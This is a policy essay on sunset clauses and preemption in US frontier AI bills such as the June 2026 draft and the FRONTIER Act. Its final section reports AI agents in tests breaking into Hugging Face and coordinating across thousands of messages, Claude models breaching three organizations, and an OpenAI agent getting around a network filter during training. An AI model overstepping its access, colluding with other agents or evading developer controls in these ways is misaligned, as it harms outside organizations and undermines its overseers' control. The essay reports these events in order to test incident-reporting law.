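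Congress could make renewal easier by writing a fast-track procedure into the original law that guarantees a vote by a set date and requires only a simple majority in the Senate. It has used such procedures for trade agreements. It could not let one chamber renew the law by itself, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that changing legal rights and duties requires action by both chambers and presentation to the president.

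### Cases and reports still open on the last day

Suppose a developer hides a serious incident in month 35, and the Justice Department finds out in month 38, after the duties have expired. The pages of the June draft that set the duties and their expiry don't cover this case, but a general federal statute partly does. Since 1944, it has preserved penalties and liabilities incurred under a temporary law before that law expired, unless the temporary law provides otherwise. The government could still sue over the hidden incident, for up to $1 million for each day of violation before the expiry date.

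The general statute does much less to preserve duties that were not yet due when the law expired. The draft gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. A company that discovered one ten days before expiry could let the law lapse without reporting it, because the deadline would fall five days later. An auditor halfway through an inspection would probably lose its right to see the company's records, and a court order requiring future compliance would have no duty left to enforce.

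Some of the draft's time limits run past its end date. The section that requires developers and auditors to keep audit records for five years expires after three. It also exempts audit reports from public records requests and gives auditors immunity from most lawsuits if a model they checked later causes a catastrophe. If those protections ended in year three, an auditor could face a lawsuit in year four over a model it had approved in year two. Courts might avoid some of these results, but the drafters could prevent the disputes by adding a few lines stating which duties and protections continue after the section expires.

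### What would be in force in year four

If Congress let the June draft expire, developers would no longer have a federal duty to publish safety frameworks, report incidents or hire auditors, and states could again enforce laws aimed at AI development. If only the preemption of state laws expired, as readers of the summaries might assume, developers would be subject to both the federal duties and the state laws. A company might then have to report the same incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to the federal government within 15 days.

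State laws that already existed would probably become enforceable again without a new vote, because federal preemption stops a state from enforcing a law but does not repeal it. In a similar case, *Butler v. Goreley* (1892), Congress had repealed a national bankruptcy act that had displaced Massachusetts's insolvency law. The Supreme Court held that the repeal removed an obstacle to the state law and that Massachusetts did not need to enact it again.

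A law that a state passed during the three years would be less certain to be enforceable afterwards, because the draft forbids states to "establish" such laws as well as to enforce them. A cautious state legislature would pass the law again after the federal ban ended, or write it from the start to take effect then. A revived law would probably not apply to what companies did during the ban.

In practice, a state might have little left to revive. New York's regulator depends on payments from the companies it oversees and could lose its staff after three years without them. Illinois's first independent audits are due in 2028. If the draft had become law in 2027, Illinois would have reached 2030 without ever trying its own system.

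The actual text also gives both sides more reason to renew than the mistaken reading does. If Congress deadlocked, developers would lose their protection from state laws, and people who want federal safety rules would lose those rules. If the preemption alone expired, only developers would need a new vote, so supporters of the federal rules could demand something in return or wait. The losses under the actual text might still be unequal, since a company could prefer three nearly identical state laws to federal audits every six months and lobby for expiry.

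### How many audits Congress would see

The draft requires a large developer to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and "semi-annually thereafter." The table below uses a hypothetical example in which the president signs the bill on July 1, 2027, and the first audit is finished exactly a year later.

| Date | Month | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| August 30, 2027 | 2 | Deadline for setting up the Center |
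| December 28, 2027 | 6 | Deadline for opening a channel for incident reports |
| January 1, 2028 | 6 | Director's first report to Congress |
| July 1, 2028 | 12 | Safety frameworks due; first audit |
| January 1, 2029 | 18 | Second audit; director's second report |
| July 1, 2029 | 24 | Third audit |
| January 1, 2030 | 30 | Fourth audit; director's third report |
| July 1, 2030 | 36 | Fifth audit due; duties and preemption expire |

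At best, Congress would have four rounds of audits before the expiry date. The fifth would come due on the day the requirement ended.

The real number would probably be lower, because the draft says when a developer must retain an auditor but sets no date for the first report. If each audit took six months, three reports would arrive, in months 18, 24 and 30. Congress also needs time to hold hearings and write a bill. A committee that began in October 2029 would have three reports per company on the fast schedule and two on the slow one.

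Even the first audit might be late. The Commerce Department would have two months to set up the Center and another three to appoint a director, who would then have to write licensing rules, collect public comments and review applications before any company could hire a licensed auditor. The draft sets no deadline for those rules. The FRONTIER Act does better because it gives the government 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the time limit for the most demanding audits starts only once a licensed auditor is available.

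Members of Congress would not automatically see the audits either. Reports would go to the director, who would publish periodic summaries of findings across companies. If five developers each had three audits, the case for renewal would rest on 15 reports that most legislators knew only in summary. That could be enough to tell whether companies were following their own safety frameworks, but it would be weak evidence of whether the law had prevented a catastrophe, because catastrophes would be rare with or without the law.

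The starting dates also differ. The preemption section has no delayed starting date, so states would have to stop enforcing their laws at enactment, while the federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin a year later. States would be unable to enforce their framework requirements for the full 36-month term, and the federal requirement would apply for only the last 24 months.

A three-year law also expires under a different Congress from the one that passed it, because each Congress lasts two years. In this example, the president would be different too. Members who negotiated the bargain in 2027 might have retired or lost their seats by then, which weakens any private promise about what the review would cover.

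### How far AI could move in three years

The research organization METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its results for 2024 and early 2025 alone suggested a doubling time closer to four months.

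If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a term of *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d).

If the horizon doubles every four months, it would double nine times in a 36-month term and grow 512-fold. If it doubles every seven months, it would double a little over five times and grow about 35-fold. Suppose the best model on the day of enactment could manage tasks that take a person one hour. By expiry, the best model could manage tasks of about 35 hours (nearly a working week) at the slower rate, or 512 hours (about three months of full-time work) at the faster rate.

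These figures roughly quantify Fiefia's complaint that three years is a lifetime in AI, but they are extrapolations and are sensitive to the doubling time. Changing it from four months to three would raise the result from 512-fold to 4,096-fold. Progress could also slow down. A model that can do tasks 512 times as long does not become 512 times as dangerous, because the tests mostly measure software work and not, for example, help with biological weapons. But even at the slower rate, legislators would probably be renewing a law for systems very different from those they had in mind when they wrote it.

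If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow almost threefold in the six months between audits. The latest audit findings could therefore be well out of date when Congress voted.

A term short enough to keep up with the technology would leave Congress almost no evidence about whether the law worked. To limit growth within one term to tenfold, the law would have to expire after about 13 months at the faster rate or 23 months at the slower one. The June draft's first audit comes in month 12, so Congress would have at most one audit when it voted on renewing a 13-month law, and at most two for a 23-month law.

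Congress could put the definition and the duties on different schedules, reconsidering the compute threshold every year and the audit system every four or five years. The June draft partly does this with its annual recommendations on definitions, but Congress would not have to vote on them.

### What the FRONTIER Act kept

The FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on July 23, contains none of the three-year sunsets in the June draft. The sponsors had released that draft for public comment, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The press release on the new bill, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), emphasized clear rules and a uniform national standard but did not explain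 why the sponsors had removed the sunsets.

They had also said little in June in favor of the dates. The closest thing to a defense came from Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who said the draft "ensures Congress remains engaged as this technology continues to evolve" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). That would be a natural argument for a sunset clause, but she didn't mention one.

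The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act replaces expiry, which would have forced Congress to revisit the law, with reviews by officials. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would review the rules on safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, so lowering them would require an act of Congress. The bill also drops the June draft's annual report to Congress, which would have recommended new definitions and identified gaps in the law.

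The bill also redefines the classes of companies. A large frontier developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. It would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed organization to assess at least every six months whether their safety measures are good enough.

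The emergency orders are the only provisions that expire after a set time. They would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue a second one against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed. A final order would last 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary would have to make a new written finding, based on the facts at that time, before it expired.

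These orders are a good small-scale example of a sunset clause. The law sets the test for renewal and identifies the official who applies it, and the term is short enough for the evidence to stay current. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days of issuing or renewing an order, but Congress does not have to vote, so a congressional deadlock could not end the restriction. This system works better for a decision about one company's model than for a general law, because an official can reexamine one model every 90 days far more easily than Congress can reexamine an entire statute.

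### What section 9 preempts

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still pass laws that apply to businesses generally, regulate how people use AI, protect minors, or set rules for the state's own purchases.

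This is narrower than the June draft, which would have displaced any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" presumably means obligations beyond the federal ones, but a state could argue that it covers only obligations adopted after the federal law, which would leave those existing statutes in force.

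The whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas. That matters more than it would have under the June draft, because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

Section 9's preemption also covers far more developers than the federal duties, which apply to companies that train models above 10^26 operations. It applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. Model C from the earlier example is highly capable but falls just below the threshold. Its developer would have no federal duties for that model, and states could not require it to disclose the model's catastrophic risks.

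The June draft had the same mismatch between narrow duties and broader preemption, but only for three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would last until Congress changed the law. States could otherwise cover what Congress missed, but permanent preemption would prevent that. A sunset on section 9's preemption alone would let states fill those gaps once it expired, even if the federal duties stayed in force indefinitely.

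### The November revision and the new Congress

In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would switch to floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. It would also widen the duty to report incidents. Companies that rely on AI to build the next models with few people involved (recursive self-improvement) would face extra disclosures and audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

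Floor preemption would change the outcome for Model C. A state law covering models below 10^26 would be stricter than a federal law that did not cover them, so it should survive. California's slower deadline for reporting incidents would be replaced by the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. Illinois's audit rule is harder to classify. It requires less of the largest companies than the federal bill does, but it would also cover some companies that fall below the federal test for a large developer, such as one with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI in three years. The result would depend on whether courts had to compare whole laws or individual duties.

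Lau and colleagues mention no new expiry dates among the changes. Floor preemption would make a sunset on the preemption less important, since states could respond to a new danger without waiting for the federal law to lapse. But it would not make Congress revisit the federal definition.

The November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9925 before the outgoing Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

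The House would then be friendlier to Trahan's version, but it would still need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed it, an override would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members, assuming every Democrat voted for it. Obernolte's support therefore still matters, even though his party will no longer control the House.

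## The argument from innovation

The sponsors of the June draft said little about why its duties should expire, but writers who worry about overregulation have argued for expiry dates on technology laws for more than a decade. They say that laws outlast the reasons for them, that early rules help large companies keep out small ones, and that legislators know too little about a new technology to write permanent rules for it. These writers disagree about the remedy, and some of their arguments are better reasons for having no law than for having a temporary one.

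### What the authors propose

The simplest proposal is for every new technology law to expire 18 months after enactment, with legislators free to pass it again if it still makes sense. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, made this proposal in a 2012 blog post for the Technology Liberation Front, *On Fast Firms, Slow Regulators, Antitrust & the Digital Economy*. He took the 18 months from Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every 18 months.

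Later that year Representative Darrell Issa proposed a two-year moratorium on new internet laws. In *Issa's Plan to Hold Back the Flood of Internet Regulation* (2012), published by the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer replied that Congress should adopt his own expiry rule instead of the moratorium, or perhaps in addition to it. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), he told a House committee that Congress should ideally preempt state and local AI rules that burden interstate commerce. If members could not agree on that, he recommended a moratorium of his own, a temporary ban on certain new AI rules at every level of government. He did not say how long it should last.

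Frazier comes closest to defending narrow scope and expiry together. In a guest essay for Newsday, he listed seven "deadly sins" of AI policy, including assuming that a technology-neutral law is future-proof and passing laws without an end date. He advised legislators to "start narrow," but he meant writing separate rules for separate uses, so that one statute would not cover both a cancer-detection system and a chatbot toy. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, he suggested two years as an example of how long a law might last.

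Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, would rather have no new statutes. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) recommends relying on general law, such as the law of negligence, fraud and defective products, and letting courts apply it to AI case by case. Unlike defenders of a compute threshold, he prefers broad standards to precise rules when technology is changing quickly.

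Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, prefer court-made law but say that any federal AI statute should be "narrow, evidence-backed, and temporary." They would pair the sunset clause with a "sunrise clause," which delays a law until the agency enforcing it has the staff and tests it needs. They also criticize compute thresholds, which California, New York and Illinois use to keep their laws narrow, because they expect many more models to exceed the thresholds than legislators intended.

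### Why they expect laws to go wrong

According to Dickinson and Frazier, a statute becomes hard to repeal because companies reorganize around it and compliance professionals come to depend on it for their living. Dickinson's longest example of a law outliving its purpose is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers. Ten years later Congress extended it to any "protected computer," which in practice means any machine connected to the internet. The act also punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access," so once every office had computers, prosecutors could argue that an employee who ignored an employer's computer policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading 6–3 in 2021.

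The history shows how far a law can drift, but it is awkward evidence for expiry dates because Congress revisited the act after ten years and made the problem worse.

The claim about large companies rests partly on the cost of compliance. Frazier reports that Fortune 500 companies spent around $16 million each to comply with the EU's data protection law and medium-sized businesses about $3 million, which was a far larger share of their budgets. Dickinson adds that large companies help write the rules. In 2018 California's legislature rushed through a privacy law, based partly on language from lobbyists, to head off a stricter ballot initiative. Dickinson argues that the law favored companies such as Google, which could absorb the costs more easily than small advertising firms could.

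Neither law closely resembles California's SB 53, whose compute and revenue thresholds already exempt small companies from most or all of its duties. The worry about small companies is therefore mainly a reason to keep a law narrow. It is a weaker reason for an expiry date, because companies that can influence the original law can also influence its renewal. Dickinson objects that each new technology statute reopens settled legal principles to bargaining among interest groups, and a sunset clause would repeat that bargaining every few years.

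The argument from ignorance comes in two versions. Dickinson bases his version on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no central body can collect it. Dickinson's example is alcohol. After a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, and a legislator would also need to know how much people value drinking and what they would do instead. He asks how legislators who can't settle that question could write wise laws about generative AI.

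Frazier thinks legislators' ignorance is temporary because they can learn from experience. He suggests speeding up that learning by having some laboratories follow one set of testing rules and others a different set.

Only Frazier's version supports a sunset clause. If a legislature can never get the knowledge it needs, it will know no more at the renewal vote than it did when it passed the law, and it should not have passed the law at all. An expiry date is useful if legislators learn something while they wait. With frontier AI they would learn slowly, because comparing a handful of companies could not show which rules prevent rare disasters.

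There is also little direct evidence that expiry dates help the economy. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a rise of about 27 percent in a state's real GDP per person within ten years. That is implausibly large for an effect of reviewing laws and agencies, and results varied considerably among states.

### An invented comparison of costs

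A simple calculation shows what must be true for the argument to work. All the numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the law is obsolete by its review date | 0.5 |
| Cost of an obsolete law, per year | 10 |
| Years an obsolete permanent law lasts before repeal | 8 |
| Cost of reviewing and renewing an expiring law | 5 |
| Chance that an expiring law lapses although people still need it | 0.2 |
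| Length of a lapse, in years | 2 |
| Harm from going without a needed law, per year | H |

The expected cost of the permanent law is the chance that it becomes obsolete, times the yearly cost, times the number of years before repeal:

0.5 × 10 × 8 = 40.

The expiring law always costs 5 for the review. In the half of cases where people still need the law, there is also a 0.2 chance of two years without it:

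5 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 2 × H) = 5 + 0.2H.

The expiring law does less harm when 5 + 0.2H is less than 40, that is, when H is less than 175. At the break-even point, a year without a needed law does 17.5 times as much harm as a year under an obsolete one.

H is an expected harm. If the law would cut the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cost 5,000, then H is 50 and the expiring law is cheaper. If the accident would cost 50,000, H is 500 and the permanent law is cheaper. The answer depends on H more than on anything else, and people who fear a catastrophe estimate H to be far higher than the writers discussed here would.

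The other numbers move the break-even point by different amounts:

| Change to one assumption | Expiry is cheaper while H is below |
|---|---|
| None | 175 |
| Renewal costs 10 instead of 5 | 150 |
| Chance of a lapse is 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 87.5 |
| Repeal takes 4 years instead of 8 | 75 |
| Chance of obsolescence is 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 50 |

The chance that a law becomes obsolete has the largest effect because it changes the drawbacks of both permanent and expiring laws. When laws seldom become obsolete, a permanent law wastes less money, and an expiring law is more likely to lapse while people still need it. The case for an end date is therefore stronger for a compute threshold, which is likely to age quickly, than for a duty to report serious accidents, which could stay useful through many changes in technology.

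The calculation also assumes that the legislature never renews an obsolete law. If it instead does so with probability q, and the renewed law lasts as long as the obsolete permanent one, the break-even value of H falls to 175 − 200q. If the legislature renews half of its obsolete laws, expiry is better only while H is below 75. If it renews seven out of eight, expiry has no advantage even when a lapse does no harm. The argument from innovation therefore requires legislatures to distinguish useful laws from obsolete ones when they vote on renewal, and the evidence on whether reviews change laws is mixed.

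### Objections to expiring rules

Companies have to invest to comply with a law, and an expiry date makes that investment riskier. Suppose a developer needs a $30 million security system to meet a new law. If it expects the law to last ten years, the system costs $3 million a year. If the law might end after three, the cost could be $10 million a year, which gives the developer a reason to buy a worse one. Dickinson himself argues that legal predictability encourages investment, and that is hard to reconcile with laws that come up for renewal every 18 months.

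Frazier replies that clear criteria and independent evaluators would let companies predict whether the legislature will renew a law. Permanent laws are not fully predictable either. Colorado replaced its AI law after companies had prepared for it. Frazier's reply is fairly convincing for duties to publish documents and report incidents, which need little equipment that a company couldn't use elsewhere. It is less convincing for expensive security measures. In the invented comparison, if uncertainty cost companies 2 a year during a three-year term, the break-even value of H would fall from 175 to 145.

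Another objection, inferred here from the incentives, is that a law close to expiring gives developers and agencies a reason to delay. A developer that has until month 34 of a 36-month term to install a safeguard may spend the time lobbying against renewal, and an agency may not start a long investigation in month 30. Federal law preserves penalties for violations that happen before a law expires, so a developer that missed the deadline would still risk a penalty, but this doesn't stop it from putting off work that isn't due yet. The legislature could reduce the problem by voting on renewal a year early, although it would then have a year less evidence.

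Another reconstructed objection is that opponents of regulation could use a sunset clause to deregulate quietly. A legislator who dislikes a law could vote for a temporary version, take credit for acting, and later let it expire without voting to repeal it. Dickinson and Frazier openly want to shift the burden of proof onto a law's supporters, and they write that doing nothing may be the best option.

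A sunset clause is more honest than keeping a law and refusing to fund its enforcement, because everyone can read the expiry date when the legislature votes. A temporary law may also be the only kind that can pass. But shifting the burden of proof is fair only if someone collects the proof. Dickinson and Frazier predict that the United States probably won't get laws with serious reviews, because legislators would have to pay for evaluators and explain changes of mind that might look like backtracking. They take this as a reason to rely on courts, but it is equally a reason to expect some useful laws to expire before anyone has checked whether they worked.

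Their article makes an exception where "truly novel, systemic risks emerge," accepting temporary statutes aimed at specific gaps in existing law. A frontier model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is a plausible case, since a lawsuit after an attack could not undo the harm and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill with a provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, describe the provision's definitions as broad and apparently meant to cover future technologies as well as current ones. An "automated decision system," for example, included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score and materially influenced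 a human decision.

States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like other technology, such as those against fraud or discrimination, and kept laws that made AI easier to deploy. Congress and federal agencies would have remained free to regulate AI. But the provision created no federal safety duties to replace the state laws it blocked, and critics called this preemption without protection. Frazier and Thierer answered that existing consumer, civil rights and product liability laws would still apply.

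The ban was in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions with no real connection to the budget. Congress intended that rule to be temporary but made it permanent in 1990.

To fit the rule, Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money. In late June, Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including some that protect children online. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and Cruz voted with the majority.

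The lopsided vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of expiry dates, because some supporters of preemption voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed. Still, halving the ban's term was not enough to save it.

### Whether preemption should expire too

If legislators know too little about AI to write permanent rules, they also know too little to forbid rules permanently. A ban on state AI laws is a bet that federal law and general state law will be adequate for as long as the ban lasts. Thierer accepts part of this when he calls his moratorium a learning period. But a complete ban would leave no new state rules to study, so legislators might learn which harms AI causes but not which rules prevent them.

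Frazier (2025) tried to solve this problem in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* with a draft bill, the UNITE-AI Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. A state could apply for a waiver to try its own law if the law expired within 18 months and the state measured its effects. A commission would meet at least six months before the preemption ended and recommend whether to continue it.

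The draft's expiry provisions favor deregulation even after the three years end. Every state law operating under a waiver would expire on the same day as the preemption, and the laws that the preemption had blocked would not come back into force unless later legislation allowed them. States would have to start again, so the period without state rules would probably last longer than three years.

The proposals generally give bans on regulation longer terms than regulation itself:

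| Proposal | What expires | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer's 2012 rule | Any new technology law | 18 months |
| Frazier's example clause | An AI law | 2 years |
| UNITE-AI Act | State laws allowed by waiver | 18 months |
| UNITE-AI Act | Preemption of state laws | 3 years |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise | Ban on state AI laws | 5 years |
| House moratorium | Ban on state AI laws | 10 years |

In his draft, Frazier justifies the 18-month limit as roughly the time between major advances in AI models. By that measure, his own preemption would last two generations of models, and the House moratorium would have lasted nearly seven.

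A separate argument for preemption does not weaken with time. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House subcommittee that frontier AI belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government. A laboratory cannot afford to train a different model for each of 50 states, so one state's training rules would change the product everywhere. If that is the reason for preemption, preemption has no obvious end date. But this argument supports having one national rule, and gives little support to blocking state rules while Congress passes none.

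How long preemption should last therefore depends on what replaces the state laws. If preemption comes with federal safety duties, it should end no later than the duties do, as in the June draft. Otherwise companies could keep their protection from the states after their federal duties had expired. If preemption comes alone, the argument from ignorance supports only a short term. If it became clear after two years that states needed to act, a three-year ban would prevent new state rules for one more year, a five-year ban for three, and a ten-year ban for eight, unless Congress intervened. The obsolete permanent law in the invented comparison also lasts eight years, so a ten-year ban has much the same fault that its supporters find in permanent regulation.

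A ban of eighteen months may be too short to negotiate a federal law, since it is less than the life of one Congress. But the argument from ignorance can justify a ban for only about two or three years if nothing replaces the laws it blocks.

Even a law passed for a short term may be extended. Thierer's two precedents are a 1998 ban on certain internet taxes and a 2004 law limiting federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Congress passed the tax ban for three years, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The spaceflight law now runs until 2028. Companies that benefit from a ban on rules have as much reason to lobby for its renewal as the beneficiaries of any other law.

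## The argument from safety

Some people who want stronger safeguards against AI disasters have reasons of their own to accept a narrow law, an expiry date or both. Their case consists of four separate claims:

1. A narrow law can pass now, while a broad one stalls.
2. A weak permanent law becomes a ceiling on protection, and an expiry date reopens the question.
3. Officials can check and enforce rules aimed at known dangers.
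4. If Congress preempts state laws only for a fixed term, the states get their power back when Congress does nothing.

Different people make these claims, and hardly any of them conclude that the safety duties themselves should expire. That conclusion is mostly a reconstruction.

### Passing a small law now

In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a comprehensive law would be premature. His main example is the EU AI Act. Its drafters first aimed at AI systems built for particular uses, then added a compute threshold at the last minute when general-purpose models became more important. Developers then began to get better results by using more computing power on each answer, and the threshold became a poor fit too. Leicht concludes that nobody knows enough to write the whole law, but he would pass transparency rules and build government expertise now.

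The AI company Anthropic made a more urgent version of this argument in *The Case for Targeted Regulation* (2024). It asked governments to act within 18 months and warned that waiting could lead to rushed, badly designed rules.

Neither Leicht nor Anthropic argues for an expiry date. Leicht likes transparency rules partly because they would make sense whatever form AI takes, which is a reason to make them permanent. The link to expiry, which readers have to infer, is that a legislator who doubts a rule may still vote for a temporary version of it.

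The record in Congress gives the first claim little support so far. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act as "a targeted bill" and warned that time to make good AI policy was running out (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Most of the rest of the June draft became 11 smaller bills, which cleared a House committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing.

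Preemption may be a bigger obstacle than breadth. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft could not even serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

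States have passed narrow laws, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also had narrow coverage. SB 53, which had much lighter duties, became law a year later. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 even though the tech industry group CCIA asked the governor to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Light duties may therefore matter more to a bill's chances than narrow coverage does.

Leicht also sees a political disadvantage in asking for little. A politician who calls AI the most dangerous technology ever built and then proposes a reporting requirement sounds unconvincing. Legislators looking for an issue to champion usually want a solution that matches the problem.

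### From floor to ceiling

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. After the sponsors removed the three-year limit, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the new bill for permanently restricting the states. ARI also objected that preemption would start immediately, while the private market for safety audits would take years to develop.

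Preemption creates a legal ceiling, which is removed when the preemption expires. A weak law can also create a political ceiling if legislators decide they have dealt with the problem. Only an expiry date on the safety duties could help with that, by forcing another vote. Carson and ARI don't argue for that, so this part of the second claim is a reconstruction.

Even a three-year limit doesn't satisfy Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He fears it could lock in an inadequate 2026 framework "indefinitely." For example, Congress, which has much more trouble passing AI laws than the states do, could extend the preemption without improving the duties.

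Bullock is most concerned that preemption would block state laws that don't exist yet. He expects the risks to become harder to deny, so states could pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Three years of preemption would prevent those laws when they might be most useful.

Bullock also thinks courts would read the draft's preemption broadly, by asking whether a state law in effect regulates how companies develop AI. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. He expects that, under a similar test, the draft would displace part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft would then block state laws on subjects for which it set no federal minimum standard.

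But Bullock's case for federal action also suggests a drawback of expiry. He wants the government to start hiring experts now because it can't build a competent regulator in the middle of a crisis. The June draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and let it offer higher salaries, then close it after three years. An engineer might hesitate to leave a secure job for an agency that is due to close. Bullock doesn't make this objection, but it follows from his argument.

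### Rules that officials can check

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) defend compute thresholds in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, which they sent to a California working group. They would use training compute as a first filter and add tests of what a model can do, which track danger more closely than compute does.

Any numerical threshold will become outdated, so these comments recommend that a competent agency update it on a regular schedule. To keep the agency from going too far, the law would state its purpose, for example by limiting future updates to the most advanced models. The comments support narrow definitions but rely on updates rather than expiry to keep them current.

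Checking whether a company has published a safety framework is easy, but checking whether the framework is any good is much harder. Bullock reports that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a document that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company give more detail.

He expects a similar problem with the Illinois audits. Companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so a strict auditor could lose business to a more lenient one. The law gives no agency explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. The June draft would have let federal officials set minimum standards, though it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safety measures inadequate.

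The third claim therefore holds for deciding which companies a law covers. It holds less well for making those companies safer.

### The 2026 break-ins as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

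At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

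The columnist Anita Chabria wrote in the L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* that the July conduct could have amounted to a string of white-collar felonies if a human had done it. Earlier laws might not even have required OpenAI to report it as a safety incident.

California's SB 53 was already in force. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of events:

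- access to a model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work) or their theft, if someone dies or is injured
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The last category leaves out deception during a test designed to provoke it.

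Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, uses a somewhat wider definition in his model federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). The definition includes loss of control that causes only property loss. It also covers deception without requiring evidence of a greater catastrophic risk, but exempts anything that happens in "an evaluation context."

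The table applies both definitions to the three events. Lawyers could dispute most of the answers.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under Ball's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face during a hacking test | Only if they deceived OpenAI and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably, if the victim's costs count as property loss |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations in misconfigured tests | Probably not | Probably, if the victims' costs count as property loss |
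| OpenAI agent gets around a filter during training | Only if this was deception and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | Only if getting around the filter was deception |

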